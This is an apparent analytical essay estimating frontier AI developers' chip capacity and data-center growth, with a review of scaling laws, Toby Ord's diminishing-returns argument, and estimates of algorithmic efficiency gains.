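| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0x |
| Total | 1.47 | 6.13 | | 4.2x |

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into H100e, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. Counting each chip's share of the servers and network, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090, or 830 per H100e. At those rates, 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and 2.3 million if all were GB200s. The assumed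 mix gives 1.74 million. The estimate would drop to just over 1 million if OpenAI's gigawatts also included cooling and other building loads, which Epoch AI thinks is unlikely.

OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, can be used to check the power-based estimate. Dividing the spending rate at the end of 2025 by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, close to that estimate. For the end of 2024, the same method gives 506,000 H100e, compared with 384,000 from the power figures. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew 4.5x in 2025 based on power but only 3.2x based on spending, barely faster than the world's stock. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because they are for a particular date, while the year-end spending rate has to be estimated from annual spending.

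The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The 1.4-gigawatt figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's other chips. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain the gap. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e by itself at the end of the year, so a total near 1 million is plausible.

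It is hard to decide which of Google's and Meta's chips to count. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 5.0 million H100e, that 69% of them were running, and that its AI lab, DeepMind, used 46% of the running chips. The 46% is largely a guess. Google has said that its cloud business gets about half of its AI compute, and Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models and research use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. For Meta, Epoch AI makes what it calls a "vibe-sy" assumption that the company's AI lab used about half of the running chips.

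The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because its parent company has disclosed chip numbers for the Colossus sites. In its documentation, Epoch AI estimates 635,000 H100e, slightly more than in the announcement, and allows that some of Colossus 2's next batch of chips may already have been running.

The totals also depend on whether they include the computing power that cloud companies use to run a developer's models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes it for Anthropic because Anthropic pays for it. Microsoft paid for the equivalent capacity for OpenAI's models, and including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

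### What the other chips do

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. Their share of all chips delivered rose from about 22% at the end of 2024 to 30% a year later.

Epoch AI had already argued in May 2026 that frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. That conclusion depends somewhat on installation times. If chips took six months to install, only about 12 million H100e were running, and the five medians would add up to just over half of that. But the estimates for DeepMind and Meta assume a shorter delay, so they would then be too high.

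Some of the remaining capacity runs language models from smaller developers, including open models that anyone can download. Much of it is used for other work, such as generating images and video, doing research in biology and robotics, and choosing what people see online. Meta's recommender systems, which select posts and advertisements, are also large neural networks. Meta credits them with much of a 30% increase in the time people spent on Instagram videos. These systems directly increase advertising revenue, so Meta has good reason to keep allocating chips to them even if its AI lab wants more.

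### The largest site

The capacity of the largest AI data center has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 set a record of 100,000 H100e in September 2024. Amazon's Indiana campus had 470,000 by December 2025, and Meta's Prometheus reached 760,000 in May 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 now holds the record, with about 1.5 million H100e by Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate.

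Epoch AI calculates most of these capacities from a site's power and the efficiency of the chips the owner usually buys. It estimates the power from satellite images, permits and company statements. The trend is based on only ten records. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, 90% of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x.

Growth in the largest site's capacity will probably pause next, as Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects a return to the trend, with Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. The fitted trend gives about 5 million for that date, so Hyperion would be somewhat below it but within the margin of error.

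A single training run may use only part of a record-size site. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. Developers can link several sites for one run, though this is still uncommon.

### From chips to a training run

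A cluster of 100,000 H100e has a peak rate of about 2 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. In a run of 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilization, it performs about 6 × 10^26 operations, or half as many in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilization of 40% is fairly optimistic. At the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for the main phase of training, the cluster would perform 2.3 to 5.4 × 10^26 8-bit operations. They assume much lower utilization for reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because generating those attempts is mostly inference.

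The largest published estimate for an actual run is of similar size. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the record of January 2025. No comparable estimate exists for the closed models of 2026. Developers rarely disclose the numbers needed, and even for most of 2025 Epoch AI had little training-compute data on closed frontier models. It is therefore unknown whether the largest runs are still growing at their earlier rate.

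Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this with more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Runs became about 1.4x longer each year, according to Epoch AI, which expects this to stop at around nine months because longer runs make little economic sense. Frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027. Training compute would then grow 3.6x a year instead of 5x, unless developers added chips faster.

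The largest training runs so far have used much less computation than existing hardware could supply. All of Colossus 2, running for 90 days at 40% utilization, would perform about 9 × 10^27 operations, some 18 times the estimate for Grok 4. Developers need most of their chips for other work, so they don't devote their whole fleets to a single run.

OpenAI divided its compute roughly equally between inference and research in 2025, so research would have had about 870,000 H100e at the end of the year. If final training runs still received 9.6% of research compute, the share that Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, they would use 84,000 H100e on average. That is enough for three or four runs a year of 6 × 10^26 operations each. The rest would go to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data.

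Anthropic's stock-market filing suggests it spends a larger share on research than OpenAI's half. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, with at least 66% going to training, research and its own use of Claude, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. Anthropic doesn't break down the larger category, so final runs could make up any share of it.

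### How long a developer can outgrow the world

A developer whose capacity grows faster than the world's stock takes a growing share of it:

share after t years = starting share × (developer's growth ÷ world's growth)^t

If the developer's compute grows 4x a year and the world's grows 2.5x, the developer's share grows 1.6x a year. The developer's growth must eventually slow to the world's rate, because its share can't exceed 100%.

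OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 18% of the chips in operation. If their share grew 1.6x a year, it would reach 29% at the end of 2026, 47% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2028, and would pass 100% in the summer of 2029. OpenAI's share alone was 11% at the end of 2025 and, at the same rate, would pass 100% about a year later than the combined share.

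The limit would become noticeable well before that, because the two companies would need an ever larger part of the new chips:

part of the year's new capacity needed = share at the start of the year × (developer's growth − 1) ÷ (world's growth − 1)

At the same growth rates, frontier developers would need 37% of the capacity added in 2026, 59% in 2027 and 94% in 2028. Their share of total capacity would pass 50% in early 2028. After that, growing 4x in a year would take more than all the new chips in the world, so they would also have to take over chips from other users.

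Epoch AI makes the same argument but assumes a slower change. In its example, the two leading companies start with 20% of world capacity and grow 4x a year while world capacity grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If world capacity grew 2.5x a year instead, their share would reach 80% in three years. The table starts from an 18% share at the end of 2025 and shows how the date changes with the two growth rates.

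| Growth of OpenAI and Anthropic | Growth of the world's stock | Share at which a year's growth takes all new chips | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.5x | 50% | early 2028 |
| 3.6x | 2.5x | 58% | early 2029 |
| 4x | 3x | 67% | mid-2030 |
| 3.2x | 2.5x | 68% | spring 2031 |

The 3.6x growth rate matches OpenAI's own plans, which put its data centers at a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, power would grow 2.5x a year, and the efficiency gain of 2025 (about 1.4x) would bring the growth in H100e to 3.6x. The 3.2x rate is the growth that OpenAI's spending implies for 2025. It also fits an older forecast. AI 2027 expected the two or three largest developers to have shares of 15% to 20% by December 2027, and OpenAI would reach 18% by then if it grew 3.2x a year.

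Spending in 2026 suggests that the developers are still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts compute spending growth at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

Capacity may be growing more slowly than spending, because rental prices have risen. Epoch AI reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than twice the $1.95 Epoch AI assumes Anthropic paid in 2024. The higher price is a sign that buyers are competing for a limited supply.

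Orders from the two companies could also speed up the growth of the world's stock by giving chipmakers a reason to expand. If they raised that growth from 2.5x to 3x, the limit would arrive more than two years later. A developer can also grow by taking over existing chips, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e that SpaceXAI had been using. This works only while others are willing to give up their chips, and long-term contracts tie up much of the cloud capacity.

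The limit could also come early, because DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI want more chips too. If all five developers grew 4x a year from their combined share of 38%, they would have passed 50% in the summer of 2026, and the limit would already be holding at least some of them back. The five can't all have kept up their 2025 growth for long unless the world's stock grew much faster than 2.5x a year.

Training runs could keep growing for a while after the growth of a developer's chip fleet slows. If OpenAI raised final runs from 10% to 50% of its research compute, it could train with five times as much compute on the same chips, which equals one year of growth at the 5x annual trend. But it would have to cut its other research computing almost by half, including the experiments that show which methods are worth using in a large run.

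## Why steady progress needs exponentially growing compute

Language models improve predictably with more training compute, but the gain depends on the factor by which compute grows. Going from one unit to two helps about as much as going from a thousand units to two thousand. A developer that wants steady progress from compute alone therefore has to keep multiplying it. Evidence for this pattern goes back to two papers from 2020 and 2022. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the pattern to argue that adding compute can drive AI progress only for a limited time.

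### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and measured how well each one predicted new text. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the prediction error, or loss, followed a simple formula:

loss = (constant ÷ training compute)^0.050

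Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, a drop of 3.4%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The paper's formulas for the other inputs give slightly larger drops, 5% for doubling the number of parameters and 6% for doubling the data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents these gains of a few percent per doubling as the basic form of diminishing returns in the field.

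The formula can't hold forever, because it would let the loss approach zero, and text is never fully predictable. Many words can follow "She opened the", and even a perfect model has to spread its probability over them. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend had to flatten eventually, though they had seen no sign of it.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that limit into their formula. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

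loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which they estimated at 1.69. The other two terms are the reducible part, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute C is 6 × N × D. With the best split between N and D, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate as C grows, and the exponent for compute is

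(0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) = 0.154

so the reducible part falls as C^−0.154.

The fitted numbers contained errors, so a later re-estimate is the better guide. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colors in a chart in the original paper and repeated the fit. They got an irreducible loss of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which make the compute exponent 0.178. The original paper had rounded an exponent of 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Its fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. The new fit implies an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 under the old fit, and matches the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their own model, Chinchilla.

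### What a hundredfold increase in training compute buys

| Formula | Applies to | Exponent | Left after 100x the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | the whole loss | 0.050 | 79% | 1,000,000x |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | the reducible part | 0.154 | 49% | 90x |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | the reducible part | 0.178 | 44% | 49x |

A hundredfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 21% under the first formula and cuts the reducible part by about half under the two newer ones. The reducible part is only a small share of a large model's loss, so halving it lowers the total only slightly. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and the re-estimated formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and so a hundred times the compute, would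 have a loss of 1.89, which is 4.4% lower. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) would rise from 13.9% to 15.2%, and the formula implies an upper limit of 16.2% for any model.

Under the same formula, the reducible loss falls at a steady rate only if compute grows exponentially. If a developer multiplies its training compute by five every year, the reducible loss falls by 25% every year. If it instead doubles its compute in the first year and then adds the same amount each year, the reducible loss falls by 12% in the first year, 7% in the second and less than 2% in the tenth.

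Extrapolating a hundredfold is risky, however. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to the smaller runs in the original data and used it to predict the larger ones. The formula described the full dataset well, but its predictions were poor across a fiftyfold gap in compute and got worse as the gap grew.

Training runs can also grow at a different rate from the world's stock of chips. If developers used all the new chips to serve more users, the model wouldn't improve at all. Training runs could also grow faster than the stock, as they have since 2020. At 2.5x a year, the stock takes five years to grow a hundredfold. Training runs that grew 5x a year would become about 3,000 times larger in that time, and 24% of the reducible loss would remain, compared with 44% if they grew only a hundredfold.

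### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Series*, a collection of essays written mostly in 2025, draws a general conclusion from these diminishing returns. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so equal gains need equal multiplications.
2. This is true of pre-training (the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text), of reinforcement learning and of inference.
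3. No physical or financial input can keep growing exponentially.
4. Adding compute can therefore produce steady gains only for a limited time.

Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) starts from the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the computation it requires grows that fast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had already halved the error once with a millionfold increase in compute. He said a second halving would take another millionfold increase, and after a third, "probably it's game over".

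The million is the weakest number in the argument because it counts the unpredictability of language as model error. Under the formula with an irreducible part, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, but 49 times the compute would halve the reducible part, which a better model can remove. An irreducible part would also make the loss curve bend away from a straight line on a logarithmic chart, even if the reducible part followed a power law exactly. The bend that Ord notes in Hoffmann's paper is therefore not enough to support his conclusion that returns are even worse than a power law.

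So performance improves slowly but steadily as compute grows. Ord estimates that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the re-estimated formula, each step cut the reducible loss by 53%. Halving the reducible loss is therefore roughly the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which users easily noticed.

The scaling laws included diminishing returns from the beginning. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* points out that the real disappointment would be if results were worse than the extrapolated law. Ord reports that unnamed lab employees claimed something close to this, saying that attempts to go well beyond GPT-4's scale had brought only modest gains. He suspects that the labs lacked enough good training text, in which case the laws could still be correct but developers couldn't take full advantage of them.

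### Prediction error and usefulness

One reply to Ord is that users care about correct answers and finished work rather than prediction error, and these can improve much faster. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an older model with four times as many parameters and about the same training compute. Chinchilla's prediction error on a large sample of web text was only 3.5% lower, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, which was more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher's score. A lower prediction error does not always bring a higher score, though. Nvidia's 4-bit model had a measurably higher prediction error than its 8-bit counterpart and did just as well on a test similar to MMLU.

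Small gains can also push a model past the threshold where a task becomes possible. Suppose an agent must complete 500 steps without a mistake and has the same chance of error at each one. With a 1% error rate, it finishes the task less than 1% of the time. At 0.5% it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 0.1%, 61%. Reducing the error rate per step by less than one percentage point therefore takes the agent from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not.

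Ord finds that a model of this kind fits METR's data on AI agents. Their success rate falls with the length of a task roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute a person would need to complete it. He doesn't know whether this holds outside METR's mostly technical tasks.

Even with thresholds, steady progress needs exponentially growing compute. If the error rate per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, cutting that error rate from 1% to 0.1% would take about 400,000 times as much training compute, and doubling the length of task an agent can complete would take 49 times as much.

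AI's usefulness, at least on the tasks METR tests, has risen far more with each multiplication of training compute than the loss formula suggests. METR found in 2025 that the length of tasks that agents complete half the time was doubling every seven months, and its January 2026 update, "Time Horizon 1.1", put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At 5x a year, training compute grows only 2.6x in seven months. Some of the faster progress comes from better algorithms, and some from two other uses of compute, longer answers and reinforcement learning. Ord applies the same argument to both uses.

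### Longer answers

Models such as OpenAI's o1 tend to do better the more they write before answering. OpenAI's announcement of o1 charted its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, against the compute used per question. The points lie on a nearly straight line, but Ord points out in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) that the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so steady gains in score require multiplying the compute each time.

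Ord estimates from the chart that 100 times the inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%. That is 2.2 times the compute for every 10 percentage points. He finds a similar slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. For some other combinations of model and benchmark, scores level off before 80%.

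Even a crude method should produce such a line. *Large Language Monkeys* tested models by running them up to thousands of times on the same problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Between 20% and 80%, those scores also rose in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this, but the published chart can't show it because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. He suggests looking at the line's slope and the height where it levels off. On a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, people's scores rose more steeply with extra time than the AI models' scores did.

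In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, against 32% for the best o1 result, but it used more than a thousand times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1 setting. Ord put the cost at about $3,000 per puzzle, for work that an untrained person would do for $3. In April 2025, Ord (2025) reported that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had raised its estimate for a cheaper o3 setting from $20 to $200 per puzzle. The setting first estimated at $3,000 therefore presumably cost about $30,000.

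Ord assumed that the cost of a given result falls by a factor of four a year, so matching o3's score would take about five years to become as cheap as human work. That took less than two years. By July 2026 ARC Prize had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. Ord was right that the next gain from the same model would cost several times more, but he underestimated how quickly newer models would reduce the cost of earlier gains. Well-known benchmarks may get cheaper faster than ordinary work, since developers have an incentive to train for them.

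A costly answer can also be worth its price from the start. At $120 an hour, $3,000 pays for 25 hours of an engineer's time, which is far too much for a children's puzzle but reasonable for a fault that would take a team a week to find. Users can spend heavily on such faults and use short answers for everything else. Ord objects that inference costs recur. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for a long answer every time, so having more users doesn't make each answer cheaper. The capability still exists, but high prices limit how often people use it.

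### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems, provides much less information than pre-training. In pre-training, the model gets a correction at every token it predicts, but in RL it may write a long solution and get a single grade at the end. Ord estimates that RL provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training as pre-training does.

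The returns appear to be correspondingly lower. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, Ord compares the two halves of OpenAI's o1 chart. Using 100 times as much RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, half the slope he found for inference. OpenAI's launch video for o3 covered a wider range of compute on a different version of the test, where 10,000 times as much RL compute raised the score from 26% to 88%. Both results imply that gaining 10 percentage points takes a little over four times as much RL compute, compared with 2.2 times as much inference compute.

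Ord then estimates how much RL compute would have to grow to match the improvement from one GPT generation. He cites estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold. He calculates that such an increase over xAI's Grok 4 would require five data centers the size of Colossus for every chip in Colossus, and five years of the world's electricity.

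This estimate multiplies several rough ratios, so small errors have large effects. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the millionfold increase would shrink to about 30,000-fold. The slopes come mainly from mathematics problems and from one company's charts. Ord also points out that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. This fits his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL training as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published either amount.

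Despite these poor returns, RL was a bargain at first because developers had spent so little on it. If RL compute is a fraction r of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

| RL compute at the start, relative to pre-training | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09x |
| 10% | 1.8x |
| 100% | 5.5x |
| 1,000% | 9.2x |

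Ord thinks the move from o1 to o3 was close to the first row. Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, according to a chart from xAI, and Ord expected the other leading developers to follow soon. After that, each tenfold increase in RL takes nearly as much compute as a tenfold increase in the whole training run and brings a smaller gain. Outsiders can't test this prediction directly because developers keep their RL training curves confidential.

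RL also affects inference by teaching models to make use of long answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separates the gain from longer answers from RL's other gains, using Epoch AI's data on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its presumed base model, the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He first compares the models at the same answer length, then adds the gain from letting Sonnet 3.7 write up to 30 times as much.

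| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had divided the credit about equally between training and inference. They turned off the newer model's hidden reasoning for their comparison, but its answers were still about twice as long as the base model's, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from length. Ord's correction is sound for this one model, but his conclusion that most of the gains came from inference depends on how one assigns credit. Without the RL training, the base model couldn't have made good use of answers 30 times as long, so the larger gain required both the training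 and the longer answers.

### What agents cost

If longer tasks need disproportionately more compute, METR's measurements may describe agents that few people could afford to use. Ord examines this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a METR chart that shows the length of task each agent can complete half the time at a given cost. He divides that cost by the hours a person would need for the task, which gives the agent's hourly cost. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour on this chart.

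At their most economical task lengths, all the agents were cheaper than that. Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 cost $0.40 per hour of human work, and o3 cost $40. The hourly cost rises steeply as tasks approach the limit of what each agent can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. A task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its limit of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Agents fail half of the tasks at their limit, so each success costs twice as much as each attempt.

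Ord considers this moderate evidence that even the hourly cost of the best performance is rising exponentially from one model to the next. The evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence that each agent becomes more expensive near its limit, because the chart covers only a few models and Ord didn't plot their costs against release dates. METR also estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, and Ord suspects these estimates are several times too high. If so, GPT-5's two-hour tasks could cost well below the human price.

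His conclusion that practical use will lag behind METR's trend is plausible for the longest tasks, but the length of the lag depends on how fast prices fall. On ARC-AGI, prices fell several thousandfold in less than two years. If agents' costs fell even a tenth as much, tasks that one generation of agents could barely do would be cheap for the next.

### Paying for exponential growth

No input can grow exponentially forever. Compute for the largest training runs has grown 5x a year, while the performance each dollar buys has grown 1.3x to 1.5x a year, so the cost of a run grows between 3.3x and 3.8x a year. Even at the lower rate, a cost of $1 billion would grow in nine and a half years to $100 trillion, which is close to the annual output of the world economy.

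Until such a limit, developers can afford exponentially growing compute if revenue rises at least in proportion to spending on it, because revenue from each generation of models can then fund the next. As Ord allows in *The Scaling Paradox*, financial returns may respond strongly to compute even if standard measures of quality respond weakly, since a slightly better model can win most of a market or take over a job that the previous one couldn't do. Developers might also accept poor returns for years if they expected the resulting AI to replace a large share of human labor or to find better algorithms by itself.

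If each generation uses 70 times as much compute as the last, and chips become three times as cost-effective between generations, revenue from customers has to rise more than twentyfold per generation to keep pace with the cost of compute. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast alongside their use of compute, but that doesn't show that more compute caused the growth. The companies may have bought as many chips as they could pay for with revenue and investment. They were also finding new customers, which they can't do indefinitely.

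Ord's conclusion that the gains are limited in time therefore holds, but it doesn't provide a date when they will end. It also applies separately to each way of using compute. When pre-training became harder to scale, developers turned to RL and longer answers, which were still cheap to expand, and overall progress continued. They may find another such method, but not necessarily before the current ones become too expensive. Ord cites the human mind, which reaches general intelligence without reading the whole internet, as proof that much more efficient learning is possible. If researchers found a method with a better exponent, developers could immediately use it in all the data centers they had built for the inefficient ones.

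## How far better algorithms reduce the compute needed

A developer that can't get more chips can still make better use of the ones it has. Algorithmic efficiency improves when a new method, such as a better network design or cleaner training data, lets a model reach a given performance with less training compute. Researchers combine this gain with the growth of hardware in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

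Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and another two years later with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 25x increase that matches the 5x annual growth of frontier training runs. If its methods also become 3x more efficient each year, they are 9x more efficient by the second run. Training an equally good model with the old methods would have taken 9 times as much compute, or 2.25 × 10^27 FLOP. This is the second run's effective compute, and it is 225 times the compute of the first run.

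### Matching old models and building better ones

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two rates. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier progress is how fast better methods improve the best model that a given amount of compute can produce.

Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe. An analyst picks a benchmark score and finds the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how good a model would have been if its developer had used last year's methods with this year's compute. Developers seldom run that experiment, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

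Catching up is often faster because followers can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it doesn't by itself let a developer go beyond the best existing model.

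### Estimates of the yearly gain

The standard historical figure is about 3x a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from Hoffmann's scaling law and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, with both multipliers growing exponentially over time. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add up:

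1 ÷ doubling time of effective compute = 1 ÷ doubling time of effective parameters + 1 ÷ doubling time of effective data

For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, they would double effective compute every 8 months. The actual estimate was also about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or growth of 1.8x to 5.3x a year. It covers only pre-training and leaves out later improvements such as reasoning.

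Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used capability scores instead of prediction error. Their scores come from the method behind the ECI, and they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the methods. They estimated k from Meta's Llama models, because the models within each Llama family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

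The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models in three families:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2–10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1–10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7–50x |

A lower k means that less of the improvement in AI models is due to compute and more is due to better methods. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1x to 50x. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9x.

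*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, estimates catch-up progress at 16x to about 60x a year. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on Artificial Analysis' index of benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with successively less compute. The lower figure is the median slope of these lines, and the higher is a weighted average.

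The slopes for single levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x, which suggests that the method is fragile. Each line runs through only a few models, so one wasteful early model or one wrong compute estimate can change its slope a lot. A critic on the forum LessWrong blamed two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. In response, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* removed both models, which left the median at 16x and lowered the average to 44x.

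A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also supports a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls roughly 40x a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, so the saving in training compute comes partly from using more compute for each answer.

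The table below compares the estimates. The last row is the personal guess of the Epoch AI essay's author, who also worked on the 3x and 6x estimates.

| Source | What it measures | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.8–5.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6x | 1–50x |
| MIRI | Catch-up, including later training | 16x or 60x | 2–200x (author's own view) |
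| Epoch AI | All training | 10x | 2–50x |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the gap between the 3x and 60x estimates comes from what they include. The 3x estimate excludes everything after pre-training. The 60x estimate includes gains from distillation and reasoning but mostly counts only pre-training compute, so some of the gains it attributes to algorithms came from other resources developers used. Developers may also have trained newer models for the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

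How much better algorithms seem to contribute also depends on the performance level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, on image recognition, explains that older methods can reach an easy level with modestly more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. At a hard level, older methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

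The statistical models also rely on doubtful assumptions. The 2024 estimate treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date. But if the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to tell from the data which of the two improved their models. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimated rate.

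For progress at the frontier, the evidence supports little more than a rough estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed severalfold each year. An annual gain of 3x is a reasonable cautious figure for calculations, and the catch-up rates are too high to use.

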